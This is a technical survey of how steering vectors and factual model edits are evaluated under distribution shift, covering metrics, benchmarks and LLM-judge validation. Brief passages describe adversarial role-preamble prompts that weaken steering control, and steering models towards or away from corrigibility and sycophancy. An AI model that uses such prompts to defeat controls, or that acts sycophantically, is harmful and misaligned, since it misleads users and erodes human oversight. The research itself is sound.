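# Evaluating the controllability of language models under distribution shift: metrics, benchmarks and their limits

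## What steering and editing change, and what counts as a distribution shift

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far, and writes by picking one piece after another. Steering and model editing are interventions, or deliberate changes intended to control what a trained model produces without retraining it from scratch. Steering pushes the model towards a behaviour or style while it runs, such as agreeing more with the user or refusing less often. Model editing changes one fact that the model states, such as which city a landmark is in.

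Researchers often build a steering intervention from a few hundred examples and then test it on more examples of the same sort. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, observed that earlier work had mostly not examined whether such interventions also work on other sorts of input. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, found that the evidence for steering still came mostly from clean tests.

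### Inside the model

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the probability of a text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the vocabulary held only two answers, A and B, with logits 2 and 1, softmax would give A a probability of about 0.73. If the difference were 3 instead of 1, A would get about 0.95.

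Between the input and the logits lies a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then adds two further vectors to it. One comes from attention, the mechanism that brings in information from other tokens. The other comes from a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token position at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step at layer $l$ as

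$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the vector at one position, $a$ the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. The running sum is what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum for all later layers, unless one of them cancels it. That is why steering by simple addition is possible at all: a vector added at layer 13 reaches the layers above by the same route as the model's own contributions.

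A model's activations are the intermediate results it computes, including the numbers in the residual stream, and they change with the input. Its weights are the fixed numbers, learned in training, that determine what each layer computes.

A prompt changes a model's input. Activation steering changes the vectors the model computes from that input (its activations), without changing the input or the weights. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) changes the weights, as do most methods of model editing. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights to a landscape and each run of the model to a path across it. In this comparison, fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, a prompt moves the starting point, and a change to the activations deflects the path. The paper uses "steering" only for changes to activations. Here the word also covers prompts,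 because a prompt and a vector can often be used for the same task and should face the same tests. Removing a prompt or a vector restores the original model at once, whereas fine-tuning is hard to undo. Prompting requires almost no resources, but a small change of phrasing can alter a prompt's effect.

### Building and adding a steering vector

A widely used recipe, Contrastive Activation Addition, comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The raw material is a set of multiple-choice questions with two answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. If the behaviour is corrigibility, meaning acceptance of correction by people, (A) is the positive answer. The researchers run the model on the question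 twice, once with the letter A at the end and once with the letter B, and record the residual stream at that letter. Everything before the letter is the same, so the difference between the recordings comes from the choice of answer. Averaged over a dataset $D$ of questions $x$ with positive and negative answers $y_+$ and $y_-$, the differences give the steering vector:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\left[a_L(x,y_+) - a_L(x,y_-)\right]$$

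Here $a_L$ stands for the activations at layer $L$. Averaging the differences keeps what the pairs share and cancels what is particular to each. For example, if the stream had only three numbers and two questions gave the differences (2, 1, −1) and (2, −1, 1), the mean would be (2, 0, 0). Averaging also keeps shared features other than the intended one. If A were always the positive answer, the vector would partly represent the letter A, which is why Tan and colleagues shuffled the letters before extracting their vectors.

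To apply the vector, one replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ at the chosen layer, where $\alpha$ is the strength. A positive strength should bring out the behaviour, a negative one should suppress it, and zero leaves the model unchanged. With $h$ = (1, 1, 1) and a strength of 1.5, the toy vector above gives (4, 1, 1). The layer and the strength together make up the operating point. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, while Tan and colleagues add it only at the last position. Other methods obtain $v$ differently, for example by training it directly, but many of them also add it to $h$ in the same way.

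In Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta, the average probability of the corrigible answer on 50 held-out questions was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the steering vector at strength 1, and 0.45 at strength −1. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that asked for the behaviour raised it to 0.79, and the prompt and vector together raised it to 0.93. Adding the vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was meant to raise the sycophancy score but lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. All these questions had the same format as the ones used to make the vectors, so even the good results are in-distribution.

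Steering assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Ostermann and colleagues think that approximate linearity is enough for steering to be useful. But Tan and colleagues point out that any smooth function is approximately linear in a small enough region, so a vector's success near the original examples is weak evidence that it will work elsewhere. For it to work on quite different inputs, roughly the same direction has to represent the concept there too.

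### Rewriting one fact

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) is a locate-then-edit method that finds where a model retrieves a fact and changes the weights there. Meng and colleagues represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, "is located in the city of", and Seattle. To locate facts in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, they ran it on a factual prompt, then again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which made the right answer less likely. They then repeated the noisy run, resetting a single internal vector to its value from the first run, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Resetting one vector, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, restored 8.7 of those points. Resetting only MLP outputs at that token restored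 up to 6.6 points, while resetting only attention outputs restored 1.6, so the researchers chose to edit an MLP in the middle layers.

They treat the MLP's second weight matrix, $W$, as a lookup table that maps a key vector $k$ to a value vector $Wk$. Editing the model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris then takes three steps.

1. Compute the key $k_*$ for the subject, by averaging the MLP's internal vector at the end of the name over 50 short random lead-in texts.
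2. Search, by gradient descent, for a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP produced it. A penalty keeps the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the tower stays a tower.
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ yields $v_*$, with as little disturbance as possible to the other pairs in the table.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

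The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia, summarises which keys turn up in ordinary text. The formula adds a rank-one matrix to $W$, a column vector times a row vector, so the output shifts along the same direction $\Lambda$ for every key and only the size of the shift varies. If $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_*$ = (1, 0), for example, the key (1, 0) gets the full change, (0, 1) gets none, and (0.6, 0.8) gets 60 per cent of it. A paraphrase about the Space Needle should therefore produce the new answer if its key lies close to $k_*$. A question about another Seattle landmark should keep its old answer, but it will also change if its key lies close to $k_*$. Because the key represents the subject, the edit works in one direction only. A question that starts from Paris and asks for its landmarks produces a different key.

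### Kinds of distribution shift

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) defines a distribution shift as a difference between two datasets in $p(x,y)$, the probability of input $x$ occurring together with output $y$. Since $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, either factor can change. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right output for any given input does not. In a label shift, the inputs stay the same but the right output changes. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. In a full shift, both factors change.

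For an intervention, a distribution shift is a change from the data used to build it and to choose its layer and strength. Inputs that are new relative to this data may have appeared many times in the model's original training. Researchers who claim to test an intervention out of distribution therefore have to state what differs from the intervention's own data. Hupkes and colleagues found so many studies that simply assumed a shift that they created a category for the practice, called assumed shift. Seven kinds of change matter most for steering and editing.

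Changes in wording are the hardest shift to avoid in practice, because every application wraps the user's text in its own instructions. Tan and colleagues extracted steering vectors from plain prompts on 40 datasets, then applied them to prompts with an added instruction, in the system prompt or the user's message, to show more or less of the behaviour. The questions and answers stayed the same, so this is a covariate shift. Vectors that worked on the plain prompts mostly still worked, but their average effect was weaker, and for several concepts the vectors did not transfer.

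When the answer format changes from multiple choice to open-ended, the model writes freely instead of picking a letter. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by removing the answer options from their questions and having GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. This change needs its own test because fine-tuning on the sycophancy questions reached high accuracy on held-out multiple-choice questions but did not carry over to open-ended answers, where the steering vector did have an effect.

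A prompt's language can change while the request stays the same. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested interventions built and tuned in English on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, a mean-difference vector raised the expression of the target concept by 0.31 on a two-point scale, both in English and in the other languages. But the loss in relevance to the user's instruction grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss in fluency from 0.26 to 0.58, which the concept score alone would not show.

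Topic domain is a looser notion, and it can mislead in the other direction. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) builds vectors on one question set and tests them on others. The vectors are meant to make a model's written reasoning acknowledge a cue that came with the question. For Qwen-3.5 9B, steering worked consistently only on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where vectors built on any of the sets worked. The size of the effect depended mainly on the test set. A poor score on a new topic may therefore mean that steering would have failed there even with a vector built for that topic.

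When the task changes, the standard for a good answer changes too. For example, Panickssery and colleagues built a steering vector from questions about agreeing with the user and also tested it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Agreement and truthfulness are related, but a vector that steers one may not steer the other.

The model may change as well. A steering vector fits only a residual stream of the same dimension, and the directions may differ even between two models of equal size, so usually only the method for making the vector can be transferred. Tan and colleagues repeated their method on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat and found that behaviours that were easy to steer in one tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports on ROME in a model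 that is not a transformer. Such results support the method but don't show how well a particular vector or edit would work in another model.

Adversarial pressure differs from all of these because someone chooses the inputs to defeat the intervention. Ding and colleagues held the layer and strength fixed and put a role-setting preamble before the question. On a hallucination task in Llama 2 7B, the control score of a contrastive vector fell from 0.78 to 0.67. They used prepared templates, and an attacker who searched for that vector's weak spots could presumably lower the score further. Ding and colleagues classify role preambles as red teaming (deliberate attack), translation as out-of-distribution stress, and Base64-encoded text as a hybrid, while others would call a role preamble a change of wording. Because labels vary, it is safer to compare studies by what they changed. If a test moves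 from English multiple choice to free text in Korean, both the language and the format change, so a drop in the score cannot be attributed to either one alone.

### Four questions for an evaluation

Four measurements recur in the literature. Control success measures whether the intended behaviour or fact appears more than it did before the intervention. The change in perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, indicates whether the intervention has harmed the model's fluency. Knowledge retention measures whether the model still gets right what it got right before, outside the intervention's target. It does not measure whether a control effect persists under shift. Attack success measures how often someone who tries to force forbidden behaviour succeeds.

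Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models*, name all four and call for rigorous evaluation under distribution shift. Their abstract reports success rates above 90 per cent for sentiment control and factual edits. The experiments section has no table of results. It describes the outcomes in prose and gives sample outputs, such as one from an edited GPT-J that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A reader cannot work out how many prompts were tested, who or what judged the outputs, whether any prompts differed in kind from the data used for the intervention, or how often the unmodified model would have passed. The missing baseline alone could make the success rate meaningless. If 85 of 100 continuations were already positive and the intervention raised that to 90, the success rate would be 90 per cent, but the intervention would have added only five percentage points.

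## Measuring whether steering produced the intended behaviour

Measures of steering success differ in what they count as behaviour. The narrowest use the model's choice between two letters, which a program can read exactly. The most realistic use a whole written answer, which a person or another model has to judge.

### Scores from multiple-choice questions

For a question with answers A and B, let $z^+$ be the model's logit for the letter of the answer that shows the target behaviour and $z^-$ its logit for the other letter. Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of $n$ questions on which the target letter has the higher logit:

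$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[z_i^+ > z_i^-\right]$$

Accuracy does not reflect how close each choice was. If steering raised the target answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.45 on every question, accuracy would stay at zero, whereas a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 would take it from zero to 100 per cent.

The average probability of the target answer removes this cliff edge. Panickssery and colleagues used it for their corrigibility result, the rise from 0.57 to 0.83. It applies softmax to the two letters alone and averages over the questions:

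$$\bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{z_i^+}}{e^{z_i^+}+e^{z_i^-}}$$

Probability saturates near 1, so a steering vector can look weak simply because the model needed little steering. Adding 1 to $z^+ - z^-$ raises the target's probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if the model was undecided, but only from 0.98 to 0.99 if it already strongly favoured the target.

Tan and colleagues avoid the softmax and use the logit difference itself:

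$$m_i = z_i^+ - z_i^-$$

The logit difference is expected to respond more linearly than the probability to changes in the activations. On a single question, the two measures always rise and fall together, but their averages can rank two vectors in opposite orders. Suppose two questions start with logit differences of 0 and 4. One vector adds 1 to the first question only, and another adds 2 to the second question only. The second vector has twice the mean effect in logits (1.0 against 0.5), but it raises the average probability by less than one percentage point, against almost twelve for the first. Probabilities saturate near 0 and 1, while the logit difference has the opposite weakness of fully counting changes that nobody would notice in the model's answers. A move from −6 to −3 is large, yet the model still gives the unwanted answer about 95 per cent of the time.

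All three scores depend only on the two letters, A and B. If a strong vector makes the model start its reply with "I" instead of A or B, the difference between A and B may not change. Tan and colleagues found that A and B consistently had the two highest logits on their prompts, which justifies ignoring other tokens there. Anyone using larger steering strengths or another model should repeat the check and report the two letters' combined probability.

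### The steerability slope

A single strength gives a single point, and a lucky choice can flatter a vector. Tan and colleagues measure the mean logit difference $\bar m$ at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fit a straight line by least squares. They call its slope the steerability of the dataset:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k (\alpha_k-\bar\alpha)\left(\bar m(\alpha_k)-\bar m\right)}{\sum_k (\alpha_k-\bar\alpha)^2}$$

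Here $\alpha_k$ is the $k$-th strength, $\bar\alpha$ is the mean strength, and $\bar m$ without an argument is the mean over all strengths. Suppose the mean logit differences are −0.5, 0.2 and 1.1 at strengths −1, 0 and 1. The strengths average zero, so the numerator is (−1)(−0.5) + (0)(0.2) + (1)(1.1) = 1.6. The denominator is 2, so the slope is 0.8. Each unit of strength adds about 0.8 to the model's preference for the target answer.

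The slope does not show whether the vector works at negative strength, positive strength or both. Mean differences of −1.6, 0 and 0 also give a slope of 0.8, although this vector suppresses the behaviour at negative strength and has no effect, on average, at positive strength. A plot of the points would show this.

The slope of a line fitted to points averaged across inputs hides disagreement between those inputs, because it equals the average of the slopes fitted to each input separately. If 60 per cent of inputs have a slope of 2.0 and the other 40 per cent have a slope of −1.0, the average is 0.6 × 2.0 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.8. Increasing the steering strength would then make the model behave less as intended on 40 per cent of inputs, even though the average slope is positive.

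### Inputs that move the wrong way

In 2024 Tan and colleagues computed the slope for each input in 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of multiple-choice questions that a language model had written to test other models' traits and opinions. They tested Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 on questions from the same datasets as the questions used to build the steering vectors. On several datasets, almost half the inputs had a negative slope. In some datasets with low slopes, the inputs split into two clusters, as in a set of questions about taking a small reward now or a larger one later. The researchers repeated the search for the best layer on the least steerable datasets and almost always found the same layer, so a badly chosen layer does not explain the failures.

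A steering vector with no systematic effect would push about half the inputs each way by chance. When the share of inputs that move opposite to the intended direction is near 50 per cent, the vector is about as likely to push any one input the wrong way as the right way. The average effect can still be positive if the inputs that move the right way move further.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports similar figures on the same kind of data. It compares vectors built from several types of prompt, each with 250 training and 500 test questions per dataset. Every prompt type raised the mean logit difference, but 29 to 43 per cent of all inputs moved in the wrong direction, depending on the type. The share was around half for the six least steerable datasets.

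Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports three numbers side by side, which is a sensible minimum: the slope, the average change in logit difference at a fixed strength, and the share of inputs for which that change is negative,

$$P(\Delta m_i < 0), \qquad \Delta m_i = m_i^{\text{steered}} - m_i^{\text{unsteered}}$$

This share is measured at one steering strength, whereas a count of negative slopes uses the whole range of strengths. An input whose logit difference rises and then falls could count as a success by one measure and a failure by the other, so a paper needs to state which it used.

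### Steering towards a letter

Part of the variation in Tan and colleagues' results came from the answer format. They had shuffled the answers before building the vectors, but the vectors still worked better when the target had a particular letter or, in yes-or-no questions, a particular word. The favoured letter was B for one corrigibility dataset and A for one about self-awareness. "Yes" tended to be easier to steer towards than "No", though this varied between datasets. The bias accounted for much of the variation between inputs on some datasets but left most of it unexplained on others.

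Models are known to prefer certain letters even without steering. Adjusting the logits can correct for this starting preference, but it does not help here because it leaves the model's response to the vector unchanged. Evaluators can instead report the slope separately for each letter and word.

A more direct test is to keep the vector and the questions the same but change which letter stands for which answer. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did this with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours in particular settings as taboo, normal or expected. The vectors were built with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. In one test, A stood for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. A vector that had captured the idea of "expected" should now steer the model towards A, while one that had captured the letter should still steer it towards C.

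Steering mostly favoured the original letter rather than the original meaning. With the original assignment of letters to meanings, it raised the target answer's advantage by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale, after the researchers subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length. Across the five other assignments, the advantage of the original letters still rose by between 3.00 and 4.13, while the advantage of the original meaning changed by between −0.97 and 2.18. These are averages over four models, but one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, followed the meaning in a larger test that also varied the symbols and the order of the rows. The average result on another dataset, of actions labelled bad, ok or good, also followed the meaning.

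Unlike Tan and colleagues, Gao and colleagues had kept the letters fixed when they built these vectors. When they averaged vectors from all six letter assignments, Llama and Gemma followed the meaning instead of the letter, while Mistral still slightly favoured the letter. Balancing the letters is therefore worth doing, but given both sets of results, it would be unwise to assume that it has worked.

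### From letters to free text

A steered model can choose the intended answer to a multiple-choice question but fail to show the intended behaviour when it answers freely. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Llama 2 7B Chat was steered towards corrigibility while a system prompt told it never to let users change it. Asked in multiple-choice form whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone, the steered model chose the answer that agreed, but when the researchers asked the same question without the answer options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. This is one question with one random seed, so it shows that the gap can occur but not how often.

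They went on to list four properties that an evaluation should have.

- It should test the model in open-ended generation, or more generally in the setting where people will use the intervention.
- It should take account of the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, and not only of the text that happened to come out.
- It should allow comparison between behaviours. Counting words such as "bride" and "groom" works for steering towards weddings but has no equivalent for steering towards factual accuracy.
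- It should compare the steered model with an informative baseline, especially on inputs where the unsteered model does not already show the behaviour.

Their example for the second property concerns short-sightedness. A steered model had to complete a sentence about whether to take a new car now or a better one in a year. It wrote that it preferred the "latter" option, which made it look as if steering had failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a next-token probability of 0.39, so another random seed could easily have produced the opposite answer. Several of the less likely tokens were also short-sighted, whereas none of the ten most likely tokens had been short-sighted before steering.

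Pres and colleagues' own metric uses replies that GPT-4 wrote in advance, some showing the behaviour and some opposing it. It measures how much steering raises the log-likelihood of the first kind and how much it lowers that of the second, concentrating on the replies where the unsteered model's preference was weakest. The separate measurements showed that, on the hardest quarter of the replies, the short-sightedness vector lowered the likelihood of opposing replies by 0.05, as intended, but also lowered the likelihood of replies showing the behaviour by 0.02. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that Llama 2 might never write the replies that GPT-4 supplied. In that respect, the metric falls short of their own first property.

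The usual alternative is to let the model write and have an LLM judge, a second language model with a written rubric, score the result. If $J(x,y)$ is the judge's score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, the effect of steering is the average paired difference:

$$\Delta J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[J(x_i, y_i^{\text{steered}}) - J(x_i, y_i^{\text{unsteered}})\right]$$

A judge scores only the sampled text, so the car example would pass or fail by chance. Sampling several replies per prompt reduces this problem. Some studies subtract the score at strength −1 from the score at strength +1, rather than comparing with the unsteered model. This difference is ambiguous in the same way as the slope, because suppression alone can produce all of it.

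Gao and colleagues compared multiple-choice and free-text results on a larger scale. They tested Panickssery and colleagues' published vectors for three behaviours in two Llama 2 models, using three LLM judges to score 918 free-text replies from 0 to 10. The hallucination vector increased hallucination in both formats. The refusal vector clearly raised the multiple-choice score in both models but did not increase refusal in free text (estimated effect −0.13, 95 per cent interval −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector did not raise the multiple-choice score but raised the free-text score by 1.11 points. The two formats used different steering strengths and scales, so only the direction of the effects is comparable. Even so, a researcher relying on multiple choice would have kept the refusal vector and discarded the sycophancy vector.

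Other evidence supports the use of multiple choice. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) ranks several ways of computing a vector, and the difference of means did best on most datasets in both formats. Tan and colleagues defended their use of multiple choice by citing earlier studies in which the two formats generally agreed. These findings are compatible with Gao and colleagues' results, because multiple choice may be good enough to decide which method of building vectors is generally better and still be misleading about whether a particular vector changes what a model writes.

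### How specific the target is

Free text also raises the question of what exactly the model should express. A vector that makes a model more enthusiastic may be useless to someone who needs a particular phrase. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built the benchmark SteerEval to test this. Each target belongs to one of three levels:

1. What to express, for example more redundancy.
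2. How to express it, for example by restating each point at once in other words.
3. The exact form it should take, for example text that includes "(i.e.,".

The benchmark has three domains (language features, sentiment and personality), with eight concepts at each level of each domain. Each concept has 70 training, 30 test and 5 validation questions, which makes 7,560 questions across all concepts. Each question has one answer that matches the concept and one that does not. A language model wrote the material, then rewrote the questions so that their phrasing would not give the concept away. Human annotators reviewed the data. The steered models answer in free text, and GPT-4.1 mini scores how well each answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. It also scores fluency and instruction-following.

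The concept scores below are for Gemma-2-9B on language features. DiffMean is a mean-difference vector, RePS is a vector trained on the preferred and rejected answers, and the zero-shot prompt is an instruction without examples.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.16 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Zero-shot prompt | 2.53 | 2.84 | 2.85 |
| DiffMean | 3.12 | 2.70 | 0.14 |
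| RePS | 2.87 | 2.36 | 2.07 |

The DiffMean steering vector had the best score at level 1 but scored the same as no steering at level 3. Its gains over the unsteered scores at levels 1, 2 and 3 were 1.96, 1.75 and 0.00, while the prompt's were 1.37, 1.89 and 2.71. An evaluation that stopped at level 1 would have ranked DiffMean above the prompt.

RePS also adds a vector and reached 2.07, so DiffMean's failure can't be explained only by vector addition being too blunt for exact wording. The way DiffMean computes its vector must matter, and the steering strength might too. Xu and colleagues chose the strength for each concept using the validation questions, and they selected 1 for six of the eight level 3 concepts, compared with 3 to 8 at level 1. Presumably larger values did not help enough to justify the damage, and the researchers do report examples in which stronger steering harmed the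 text without producing the required wording. DiffMean also failed at level 3 in the other two domains and in the other two models, where its scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.41. Zero-shot prompting also did worse at level 3 on language features in Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 1.89 compared with 3.01 at level 2.

An LLM judge is an odd choice at level 3, because a simple search can determine without error whether a text contains "(i.e.,". Xu and colleagues warn that judges may give too much or too little credit for such fine-grained targets, and that readers should treat the scores as approximate.

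### How well judges agree with people

AxBench, a benchmark for comparing steering methods, provides a widely used set of judge prompts. Yang and colleagues, who reuse these prompts with the same judge, GPT-4o mini, report a validation in which five people each rated 30 steered texts from Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge's ratings and the people's, and 0.57 among the people's own ratings. So the judge agreed with people about as well as another person would have, but the people agreed only loosely with each other. Such a small sample from one model is also weak evidence of how the judge would perform on other models or languages.

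More recent checks are larger, and their results depend heavily on the quality in question. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, rated 1,200 texts themselves without knowing which method had produced them. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected if the raters labelled independently. (They used a weighted version that gives partial credit for near misses.) Kappa between judge and human was 0.78 for whether the concept was present, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction. On 30 texts that all the raters scored, kappa between people averaged 0.82. The low figure had a specific cause. In 176 cases the judge gave full marks where the human gave half, mostly because the text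 restated the prompt instead of carrying it out. For "Explain a belief", the model had defined the word "belief". The researchers found this by tabulating the judge's scores against the human ones, which takes minutes and is more useful than any single coefficient.

Concrete targets are easier to judge than abstract ones. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) steers text towards the concept behind a word, and three annotators labelled 200 of its outputs. The annotators' majority agreed with 84 per cent of the successes the judge identified, and the judge identified 79 per cent of the successes the majority did. Agreement was highest for words such as "clinic" and "airport" and lowest for "belief" and "ambiguity", where the annotators also disagreed most with one another. Steering towards human values is even harder to judge. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026),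 kappa was 0.51 between the judge and people and 0.39 between different LLM judges. The annotators nevertheless confirmed the main comparison, preferring the steered reply on 33 per cent of target items for one method and 15 per cent for the other. A judge that is unreliable on single texts can still rank two methods correctly if its errors affect both equally.

Over-steered text needs a category separate from successful steering. A steering vector for emojis can produce a sentence with one emoji or a long string of them, and both would pass a rubric based only on whether emojis are present. The judge in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) labels text as under-steered, successful or over-steered, and its labels agreed with human annotation at a kappa of 0.83 on 600 texts.

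Some validations provide little evidence. The one in *MetaSteer* (2026) used only 50 texts and a single annotator, so there is no way to tell how much people would have disagreed with each other, although its agreement of about 0.70 looks respectable.

### Validating a judge and correcting its errors

The texts used to validate a judge should come from the evaluation itself and cover every method and strength, including no steering. At least two people should rate each text using the judge's rubric, without knowing the method, the strength or the judge's score. In a good example from Gao and colleagues, two annotators scored 180 replies at three strengths, and a third person, also blind to the conditions, settled the 17 cases in which they differed by three points or more. The judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with the final human scores.

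They also compared the effects of steering, which many validations omit. For each combination of model, behaviour and strength, they computed the change from the unsteered replies, once from the judges' scores and once from the human scores. The two sets of changes had a correlation of 0.89 and matched in direction in 10 of 12 cases. The direction of the change is often the whole conclusion, so the two mismatches are more useful to know about than a correlation of 0.93.

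Raw agreement and kappa can each mislead, so a report needs both, along with the table of judge scores against human scores. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two annotators agreed on the sentiment of 98 per cent of texts, yet kappa was near zero because nearly all the texts had the same sentiment. If each of two raters labels 99 per cent of texts positive, they will agree 98 per cent of the time by chance alone, and kappa measures only agreement beyond chance. An overall figure can also hide poor agreement on one type of text. In the same evaluation, the judge matched people on formality 89 per cent of the time overall but only 55 per cent of the time for informal text, so it would have been close to useless for evaluating steering towards informality.

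Once people have labelled a sample, their labels can also correct the final result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat the judge like a medical test. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the probability that it passes a true success, and its specificity $q_0$ the probability that it rejects a true failure. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

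$$p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If a judge has $q_1$ = 0.9 and $q_0$ = 0.7, and steering raises the true success rate from 20 to 60 per cent, the measured rate will rise from 42 to 66 per cent. The judge's errors more than double the baseline and shrink the gain from 40 percentage points to 24. The formula recovers the true rates from the measured ones.

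This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on steered and unsteered text, and steering may well break that condition. Suppose the vector leaves the true rate of the behaviour at 20 per cent but fills the text with words related to it. If this lowers the judge's specificity on steered text from 0.7 to 0.5, the reported rate will rise from 42 to 58 per cent, even though the behaviour has not changed. Estimating $q_0$ and $q_1$ separately for steered and unsteered text fixes this but doubles the labelling.

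The human labelling also limits precision. With 100 human-labelled successes and 100 human-labelled failures, Lee and colleagues' formula for the confidence interval gives the 60 per cent in this example a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, however many texts the judge scores. They suggest labelling about ten of each first, then using the estimated error rates to divide the remaining labelling between successes and failures.

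## Measuring whether a factual edit took hold

The measured success rate of the same edits to the same models can be about 96 per cent or about 39 per cent, depending on how researchers prompt the model and score its output. The results vary this much even though an edited fact has a definite answer, which ought to make an edit simpler to check than whether a text has become more enthusiastic.

### Reliability, generalisation and portability

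Take the edit that moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. Three metrics describe how far it has taken hold.

- Reliability, or efficacy, is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the editing prompt itself, here "The Space Needle is located in the city of".
- Generalisation is the same share for paraphrases, such as "Which city would you visit to see the Space Needle?"
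- Portability is the share of correct answers to questions that combine the new fact with something the model already knows. If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is also in France, and visitors pay for their tickets in euros.

Let $s(x,y)$ be 1 if the model's response to $x$ counts as the answer $y$, and 0 otherwise. Over $n$ edits,

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s(x_i, y_i^*), \qquad \text{generalisation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s(x_i', y_i^*), \qquad \text{portability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s(q_i, z_i^*)$$

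where $x_i$ is the editing prompt, $x_i'$ a paraphrase, $y_i^*$ the new answer, $q_i$ a question about a consequence and $z_i^*$ the answer that now follows. Papers largely agree on these averages but define $s$ in very different ways.

According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the traditional criteria for judging an edit are reliability, generalisation and locality (whether unrelated answers stay the same). *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) later proposed portability as a harder test than paraphrases, which mostly reword the relation and keep the subject's name. Portability is tested by calling the subject something else, reversing the relation, or asking a question one step removed from the edit. Most methods struggled on the one-step questions, and only ROME, its successor MEMIT (which spreads the change over several layers) and IKE (which puts the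 new fact in the prompt) scored above 50 per cent. On reversed questions, only IKE did well, scoring over 90 per cent on two models, while ROME's edits worked in only one direction, as its design implies.

Reversed questions are a fair test of an edit only when each object has one subject, as with a country and its current president. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris can still correctly name the Eiffel Tower when someone asks for a Paris landmark.

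One-step questions have a different weakness. A model that does not know where Paris is may get the country wrong even if the edit worked. The definition in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) addresses this by requiring the model to know the connecting facts before the edit, in this case that Seattle is in the United States and Paris is in France. Evaluators can ask the connecting question on its own first and drop the cases the model gets wrong.

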